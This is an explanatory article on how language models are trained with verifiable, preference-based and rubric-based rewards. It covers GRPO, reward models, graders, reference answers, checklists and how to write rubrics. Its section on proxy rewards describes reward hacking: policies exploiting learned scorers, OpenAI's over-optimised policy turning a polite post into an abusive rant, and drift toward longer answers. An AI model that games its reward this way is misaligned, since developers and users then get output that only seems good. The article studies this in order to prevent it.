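# Rubric-based and non-verifiable reward signals in language model training

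## How language models are trained on rewards, and where answer checking stops

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then to imitate example answers. In most current systems, it then goes through reinforcement learning, where the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

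Some rewards are much harder to compute than others. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a few lines of code can compare the model's final answer with the right one. Nobody can write such code for medical advice, a research report or a short story, so the reward has to come from the judgement of a person or another model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reinforcement learning now used for language models: from human feedback, with verifiable rewards, and with rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for a good answer.

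### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the answers differ because the policy picks tokens partly at random. The scoring procedure assigns a reward to every answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, and the next step uses new prompts and the adjusted policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, although this stage of training included no worked solutions to imitate.

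An algorithm that works this way needs to know whether a score is good for the prompt in question, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward that the policy can expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

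A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative advantage. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

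If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, a right answer has an advantage of 1 if 8 of 16 answers are right, but about 3.9 if it is the only right answer of the 16.

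The same division discards the size of the gap between rewards. Rewards of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 give practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This does little harm when an exact check gives only zeros and ones. But when a judge's scores vary randomly by a few hundredths, the algorithm can train on that noise as strongly as on a real difference in quality.

GRPO and PPO both limit how far the policy moves. They cap the effect of any single update and usually add a penalty that grows with KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, often an earlier version of the policy.

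### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a score computed by a mechanical check. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers kept the existing setup for learning from human feedback but replaced the learned scoring model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, where the function compares the final answer with the known one, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

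DeepSeek used the same idea at a larger scale to train R1-Zero. The model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule-based check could find it, and the training system ran the model's programs against test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs that software such as Lean can verify, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games with a winner as tasks that can be checked.

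A fixed rule is attractive because it contains no learned judgement for the policy to exploit. DeepSeek declined to use trained scoring models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. But a fixed rule can only catch the errors it checks for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a program can pass weak tests without being correct. Even an accurate check can be too narrow. The Tülu developers' check scored mathematics accurately but did not measure the other things the model was supposed to do, and in most of their experiments, the further the policy moved from its starting point, the lower its average score across benchmarks fell.

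### Why some tasks have no answer key

Three different obstacles keep a task out of reach of mechanical checking, and a task can face more than one of them.

Many tasks have more than one good answer. Two excellent research reports on the same question may draw on different sources, follow a different order and stress different findings. Cameron Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that older automatic measures work badly for such tasks because they count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and so mark down good answers that are written differently. Short texts can have the same problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts. Human readers preferred summaries produced by optimising a model of human preferences to those produced by optimising ROUGE, a standard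 word-overlap score.

Other tasks have clear right and wrong answers, but only someone who knows the field can tell which is which. A layperson, for example, cannot judge whether a recommended dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease. A program can grade a multiple-choice medical exam by comparing letters, but a doctor has to judge the answer to a patient's open question, weighing its accuracy, omissions and tone together. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of its summarisation project, notes that if a person needs a lot of research to verify an answer, collecting enough verdicts to train a model takes a very long time.

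Judging stories involves taste, so two competent readers can disagree about an ending without either being mistaken. People disagree even on much simpler tasks. In the summarisation project, the summaries were under 48 tokens and the researchers had settled on a definition of quality, yet they agreed with one another on which of two summaries was better only 73% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. Some of the disagreement surely came from inattention or near-ties, but some reflected a real choice, because people weigh brevity against completeness differently. Experts can supply missing knowledge, and a flexible standard can allow many good answers, but neither can settle differences in taste.

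### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

The first widely used substitute for an answer key was a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, learned from human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues set the template. They collected 64,832 comparisons by showing people two summaries of the same post and asking which was better. They then added an output layer that produces one number to a language model, and trained the model to give the preferred summary the higher number. Finally, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning, using that number as the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

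A statistical model from Bradley and Terry links the scores to the choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the whole set of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences between rewards.

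Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. The formula also gives each answer only one score, so a reward model of this kind averages out differences in taste. If half the readers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B the same score, as it would if no reader had a preference.

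The method nevertheless worked well. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The comparisons can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek had another of its models choose between pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

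### Proxy rewards and gaming

OpenAI described its summarisation reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences". A proxy reward is any score that training optimises in place of the quality the developers want. A test suite is a proxy for program correctness, and a reward model is a proxy for readers' opinions. A proxy can closely match quality on the answers the policy writes at the start of training, then stop matching it once the policy has shifted toward whatever the proxy scores highly.

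The result is gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. This happens without any intention, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. OpenAI tested this by weakening the drift penalty and letting the policy optimise harder against the same reward model. The summaries improved up to a point, then got worse. The most heavily optimised policy summarised a polite question about taking up gymnastics at 28 as an abusive, misspelled rant about a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby.

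Most cases of reward hacking are harder to spot. The people who compared summaries tended to favour longer ones, and the policies drifted to the longest length allowed. This was only partly gaming, because most of the gain remained when OpenAI controlled for length. Readers' preference for the larger policy's summaries over the human-written ones dropped from 70% to 65%. DeepSeek limited the risk in R1's final reinforcement learning stage by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

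### Graders and rubrics

A reward model outputs a score for an answer, such as 2.3, but no reason for it. The alternative is to write the standard down and have a general-purpose language model apply it. A language model used this way is called a grader, though many papers use "judge" or "verifier". The simplest grader reads an answer and rates it from 1 to 10. A grader can also use a rubric, an idea from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check separately and reproducibly.

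Take a user who asks whether their 70-year-old father, who is on the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a headache. A short rubric for the answer could look like this:

- Essential: warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.
- Important: advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about a safer painkiller.
- Important: names signs, such as a sudden severe headache, that need emergency care.

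The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. The rubric leaves wording, order and length open, so very different answers can earn full marks. It also shifts much of the expertise from grading to writing the criteria. Someone with medical knowledge has to know that the bleeding risk matters, but the grader only has to find the warning in the text. Rubrics help less with matters of taste, because the person writing the criteria has to choose whose taste to follow.

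Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI observed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that language models were more accurate when deciding one specific thing, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a whole answer against a long policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", which a program checks. With a longer rubric, a fallible model does the checking, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* identifies dependence on that model's quality as the drawback of leaving verifiable domains.

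### From comparisons to written criteria

Rubric rewards developed through several projects that put the standard of quality in writing instead of relying on human choices to convey it. In the 2020 summarisation work, the standard was only implicit in tens of thousands of choices between summaries.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a list of about ten written principles. A language model picked the less harmful of two answers according to a principle. A preference model trained on those picks and on human choices about helpfulness then supplied the reward.

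Mu and colleagues removed that intermediate step in 2024. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains judgmental language", and added a weighted sum of the grader's verdicts directly to the reward during training. Their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety.

Both projects applied the same fixed rules to many prompts. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues instead gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote using a reference answer as a guide. They trained models with these rubrics on medical and scientific questions, where the rubrics worked better than a grader's single overall rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior over what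 matters in any answer, fixed before the prompt is seen, and a prompt-specific rubric as what that prior becomes once the prompt is known.

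## Choosing a reward when there is no answer key

Developers who want to train a model on medical questions or stories first have to decide what to compute the score from. They have six main options. Applied to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, they work like this:

- A reward model trained on human comparisons reads the question and the answer and returns a number.
- A grader reads the same two texts and rates the answer from 1 to 10.
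- A grader reads two answers to the question and picks the better one.
- A grader reads the answer next to a reference answer, which a doctor or a stronger model wrote, and rates how well it compares.
- The training system places the reference answer after the policy's reasoning and computes how probable it is under the policy. This takes no grader.
- A grader checks the answer against a rubric written for this one question.

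A trained reward model can score an answer to any prompt, and so can a grader that uses no reference or rubric. References and rubrics take more preparation because an expert or a strong model has to write one for every prompt, but they give the grader knowledge about the prompt that it may lack.

### Single ratings and comparisons

Asking a grader for a single rating takes only a short instruction, but the ratings can be very coarse. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model rate Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" from 0 to 100. It gave 100 both to a clean translation and to a jumble of fragments from several languages. Skywork, a reward model near the top of a public leaderboard, separated the two, with scores of 25.5 and 0. But when a prompt asked for the word "dense",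 Skywork gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences that contained it. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

Comparing answers in pairs avoids the problem of coarse ratings, because the grader has to choose between two answers even if it would rate both 8. This only ranks answers to the same prompt, but that loses little with GRPO, which doesn't compare answers across prompts. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since five answers make 10 pairs and the 16 answers per question in R1-Zero's training would make 120. Graders can also favour an answer because of its position, and running each pair in both orders to correct for this doubles the number of comparisons.

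### A rubric for each prompt

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained the same policy with four rewards: a grader's direct rating, a rating against a reference answer, a generic rubric, and prompt-specific rubrics.

About 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts came from public datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric labels the formula and the figure of 150 as essential, and the reason for the partial dose as important.

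Some references contain much less information. The reference for a chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so most of the seven criteria had to come from the wording of the prompt and what o3-mini had learned in training. The prompt asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric copies the misspelling in a criterion that rewards explaining the term.

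Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

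In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report gains over direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24% to about 31%. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them. GPQA-Diamond checks only which option the policy chose, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that training improved more than the ability to satisfy rubrics.

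The lead over rating against a reference answer was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues call it "small but consistent". A further experiment helps to explain why. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
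| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |

Compared with direct rating, a reference alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference added 12.0. Either one alone gives about two-thirds of the combined gain, so their benefits partly overlap. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it "significantly surpasses" it. That margin is too small to mean much, since another of their runs using o3-mini rubrics without references scored 32.4%.

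References also mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. Without references, rubrics from six models produced policies that scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with GPT-4o's rubrics giving the best result. Giving o3-mini the references raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%, above all six. Human-written rubrics did slightly worse than o3-mini's with references, so for these prompts, criteria written by paid experts had no clear advantage over those a capable model wrote from a good reference answer.

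Other runs varied the contents of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped. Removing the criteria about common mistakes did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that these criteria were weak because predicting a model's typical errors takes human expertise. Removing the labels that mark each criterion as essential, important or optional raised the score to 38.8%.

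Generic rubrics did worse than prompt-specific ones. The generic rubric required every answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful. It didn't include facts the grader could check, such as the correct dose of 150 milliequivalents. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for research reports. Rubrics written for each query by a model trained with reinforcement learning gave a better reward signal than general criteria defined by people. They also beat prompt-specific rubrics from GPT-5, so a rubric's quality depends on more than whether it is written for the prompt.

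Rubrics can also make a small grader usable. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained policy scored 22.0% when the grader gave direct ratings and 26.7% when it used rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, rubrics raised the score only from 25.3% to 27.9%. The pattern is uneven, though, because rubrics added just 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter grader.

A model can also learn rubrics from human comparisons, as a reward model does. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric and another uses it to choose between two answers. The training signal is 1 if the choice matches the human's and 0 if it doesn't. The standard stays readable, but training again requires a large set of comparisons.

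### Reference answers as a guide for the grader

If a reference answer provides so much of the benefit, developers might skip the rubric and show the grader the reference instead. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this first for grading and then for training in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

In the grading test, 11 open models had to pick the answer that people had preferred, on five collections of human judgements. With a basic instruction, they agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference answer from GPT-4o raised this only to 74.0%. Agreement reached 79.1% when the instruction also explained how to use the reference, for example to check facts and mark down irrelevant material. Weak graders gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.2% to 85.9%.

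Shi and colleagues used two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each policy to imitate 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. The policy then wrote five new answers to each prompt and compared all ten pairs itself, using the DeepSeek-V3 answer as a reference. The researchers used the best and worst of the five for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Generating the DeepSeek-V3 answers cost about $40, and the grading took 600,000 comparisons.

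The two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a strong language model to compare a policy's answers with GPT-4's:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-grading without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-grading with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
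| Then the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Adding references to self-grading raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, enough to roughly match ArmoRM, a reward model trained on a large set of preference labels. But most of the improvement after imitation came from self-grading without references. Using ROUGE, which measures word overlap, as the reward helped far less, and the Llama policy reached only 56.4 on AlpacaEval.

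The quality of the references matters a great deal. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's answers with those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the Llama policy's AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of the drop occurred in the imitation stage, which ended at 28.7 instead of 53.9. The method therefore works best for passing on the abilities of a stronger model. A company already training one of the strongest models would need experts to write or correct the references. This may be worthwhile, because human-edited references improved even the strongest graders in a smaller test.

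References clearly helped both policies with coding and mathematics, but they helped the Qwen policy less with creative tasks. A good explanation of an algorithm will probably share its main points with the reference, whereas a good story may have nothing in common with it.

### The policy's own probability of the reference

A reference answer can also provide a reward without a grader. After the policy reasons about a question, the training system replaces the policy's final answer with the reference and computes the probability the policy assigns to each reference token. The reward is based on these probabilities because good reasoning should make the right answer more probable.

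For short answers, using the policy's probability of writing the correct answer as the reward is closely related to checking the answer. If the policy has a 70% chance of writing the correct answer after some line of reasoning, an exact check would give an average reward of 0.7 over many attempts, while the probability gives 0.7 straight away. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows that the two methods have the same objective when a question has a single correct answer in a single format, and that using the probability makes the updates less noisy.

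Most answers can be worded in several ways, so the policy may conclude "heart attack" when the reference is "myocardial infarction". *RLPR* (2025) reports that multiplying the reference's token probabilities, even with a correction for length, gives a noisy reward that is too sensitive to synonyms. For example, if a four-token reference has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9 because the third token is an unexpected word, the fourth root of the product is 0.29, while the average is 0.68. RLPR uses the average, so one unexpected word lowers the reward less.

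*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a variant that measures how likely the policy is to produce the reference answer after giving its own. In one example where the reference is 14, an answer of 14 earns 0.752 and an answer of 13 earns 0.313. Partial credit makes sense if the question asks for an estimate, but not if 13 is simply wrong.

Long answers are a much bigger problem. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several likelihood-based rewards on mathematical proofs and general instructions. For one model, the average log-probability per token of a reference proof started at −1.29. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10^(−112), which is practically zero whatever reasoning comes before it. Training with plain probability as the reward therefore achieved nothing.

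Using the logarithm of the probability avoids such tiny numbers, and it raised the average to −1.11, the same figure that ordinary imitation of the reference proofs reached. But the policy's reasoning before each answer shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and training had become an indirect way of imitating the references. The method is therefore attractive for short answers with varied wording, but there is little reason to use it for reports or long advice.

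### Checklists against reward models

Many everyday prompts have no reference answer and no expert to write one. But a user who asks for a polite email of under 100 words that mentions a refund has already supplied most of a rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues used such requirements to build checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Four small models first answered each instruction, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers and wrote a checklist of the ways in which an answer could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists worked better than training with checklists written from the instruction alone. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, 75.3% of answers met every constraint, compared with 72.8% for the instruction-only checklists.

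The same large model graded the answers, scoring each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the system averaged the scores. Language models are bad at exact checks such as counting letters, so the large model also wrote a small program for an item when it was confident that code could check it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) similarly addresses this weakness by giving rubric graders tools.

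The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, wrote two answers to each prompt. Training used DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. The comparison runs used the same training method but got their preferences from two reward models or from the large model's overall rating:

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
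|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Overall rating | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

Only checklists improved all five scores, but the paper's title overstates their advantage. Checklists did best on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer meets explicit requirements. Skywork did better on the two tests of general helpfulness, leading by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Part of that lead came from longer answers, but 4.4 points remained after correcting for length. For a Qwen model with no earlier instruction training, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training it to imitate WildChat answers raised the score to 55.8.

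The reward models were also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On RewardBench, a standard test of this, Skywork chose correctly on 89.9% of the hard chat questions and 93.0% of the safety questions, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for checklists. Yet training on Skywork's preferences lowered the policy's scores on IFEval and FollowBench, while training on checklists raised both. A developer therefore can't choose a reward based only on how well it agrees with human preferences.

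Applying checklists takes a lot of compute. Grading took 92 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, while training the policy on the results took about 3 hours on the same hardware. Cutting the scores per item from 25 to 5 reduced the grading time to 40 hours and did little harm on two of the benchmarks, but the gains on FollowBench became less reliable.

### What Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use

Large developers rarely use just one kind of reward. Chen and colleagues cite work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. The published accounts of two large Chinese models describe such combinations.

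*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. The model trained on verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and similar tasks. For creative writing and open questions, one copy of the model, the actor, wrote several answers, and another copy, the critic, ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The critic first learned to judge from collections of human and other preferences.

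The critic used three sets of criteria. The core rubrics were general and required answers to be clear and relevant, keep a conversation flowing, and stay objective without flattering the user. The prescriptive rubrics were narrow bans meant to prevent gaming. They banned answers from opening with praise for the question or explaining why they were good answers. Moonshot's staff wrote a third set for particular kinds of instruction. The critic could weigh most criteria against its own judgement, so the final ranking was not a fixed sum of scores.

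When a model grades itself, the actor and critic could drift towards favouring the same bad habits. Moonshot tried to prevent this by continuing to train the critic on answers to verifiable tasks, which a mechanical check had already marked right or wrong. The hope is that learning to recognise correct mathematics will also make the critic a better judge of essays. This is plausible for reasoning and factual accuracy, but less so for humour or style.

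Moonshot acknowledges that the rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, which would be a serious flaw in an answer about warfarin. The rules discourage hedges such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single clear recommendation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a bigger break with earlier practice. DeepSeek dropped the kind of reward model it had used for R1, which returns only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it collected prompts with rubrics and used a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek argues that a model that can reason through a hard problem can use the same ability to judge an answer. It says this approach needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

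Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both grade their own answers with the help of rubrics, which avoids the need for a separate reward model and lets the grader improve along with the policy. It is hard to tell how well this works, because neither company's description of its reward includes a comparison with a conventional reward model on the same policy. Kimi K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4o on Moonshot's own set of Chinese user queries, but that result reflects its whole training, not just the rubric-based reward. Shan and Shao also mention rubric-like criteria in GLM-5 and Qwen3, and note that developers often document these practices only in part.

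### Matching the signal to the task

None of these studies compares all six signals on the same tasks, so the matches below are based on both the studies' results and what each signal needs to work.

| Signal | Suitable tasks | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | General chat, where people can quickly tell which answer they prefer | Tens of thousands of comparisons or more; scoring is then cheap | Can favour length or other surface features, and gives no reasons |
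| Overall rating by a grader | First experiments, and tasks that a strong grader knows well | One grader call per answer | Coarse ratings, especially from small graders |
| Comparison in pairs | Creative writing and conversation | 10 calls for 5 answers or 120 for 16, and double that to test both orders | Shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good |
| Grader with a reference answer | Technical and factual questions | One good answer per prompt, plus grader calls | Depends on the reference, and can mark down good answers that differ from it |
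| Policy's probability of the reference | Short answers with varied wording | One good answer per prompt and an extra pass through the policy, but no grader | Turns into imitation when answers are long |
| Prompt-specific rubric | Expert advice, research reports and instructions with several requirements | One rubric per prompt, ideally based on a reference, plus one grader call per answer or per criterion | Misses whatever the criteria leave out |

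## Writing the rubric

A prompt-specific rubric determines what training will reward before the policy writes any answers. If the rubric's author forgets a danger or leaves a phrase vague, the mistake affects every answer to that prompt. Writing a rubric takes four steps: deciding what a good answer must contain and avoid, splitting this into criteria that a grader can judge separately, weighting the criteria, and testing them on good and bad answers.

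### From a vague criterion to a usable rubric

In the earlier example of the user whose father takes warfarin and wants ibuprofen for a headache, a first criterion might be "gives safe and accurate medical advice". Every good answer meets it, but a grader who doesn't already know which advice is safe can't apply it. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call such a criterion presupposing. They prefer constitutive criteria, which state the knowledge the grader needs. For example, "explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding" is constitutive, while "explains accurately why water expands" requires the grader to already know the explanation.

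Graders also seem to judge constitutive criteria more consistently. Four graders agreed with a fifth at a kappa of 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.61 figure comes from only 59 cases.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that criteria should be atomic, meaning that each checks one thing, and should not overlap. "Warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol" is not atomic, so the grader has no fair verdict for an answer that does only one of the two. Overlapping criteria reward the same content twice. A quick check for overlap is whether an answer could fail any one criterion while meeting all the others.

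For a shopping assistant, Zhang and colleagues gave critical criteria a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. With the same weights, a rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 3 |
| Says that he should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist approves it | 3 |
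| Does not suggest aspirin, naproxen or another anti-inflammatory painkiller instead | 3 |
| Offers a safer route, such as paracetamol or a call to a pharmacist | 2 |
| Says that a sudden severe headache, or a headache after a fall, needs emergency care | 2 |
| Explains that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and makes blood clot less easily | 1 |

A bad answer shows why the rubric includes the second criterion. Suppose an answer warns about bleeding, explains how ibuprofen affects the stomach and clotting, suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers, lists the emergency signs, and then says that one tablet with food will do no harm in the meantime. It would get full marks under the shorter rubric given earlier, but under the new one it loses 3 points and scores 11 out of 14.

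The dangerous answer still scores 11, while a brief, safe answer that says no and explains why, but leaves out the alternatives and the emergency signs, scores only 10. Training would therefore favour the dangerous answer. Doubling the weight of the second criterion raises the safe answer's score to 13 and leaves the dangerous answer's at 11.

A loosely worded criterion can reward an unhelpful answer. If the second criterion only forbade approving ibuprofen, an answer that refused to help at all would meet both it and the third, and earn 9 of the 17 points. Testing the rubric on good answers can reveal criteria that are too strict, which is probably the case for any criterion that a pharmacist's own answer fails.

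### Experts as authors

Experts know which omissions are dangerous, but their time is expensive. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 finance and legal professionals for *PRBench*, a benchmark of realistic professional questions. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, about 18 per task. Independent experts validated the rubrics.

Training usually needs far more prompts than that. If an expert needed two hours per prompt, writing rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Their HealthBench results suggest that a model given good reference answers can write rubrics as well as experts can. Experts may therefore be more useful for writing reference answers and checking a sample of rubrics than for writing every criterion.

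### Models as authors

The simplest automatic method is to show a model the prompt and ask for criteria. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics written this way on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The better answer scored higher in 70.1% of pairs on average, with ties counting as half. On the reasoning problems of JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the figure was only 53.7%, close to chance.

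One remedy is to keep splitting broad criteria into narrower ones until they distinguish between the answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks*, then filter out criteria that repeat each other or favour the wrong answers. They report gains of up to 17.7 points on JudgeBench.

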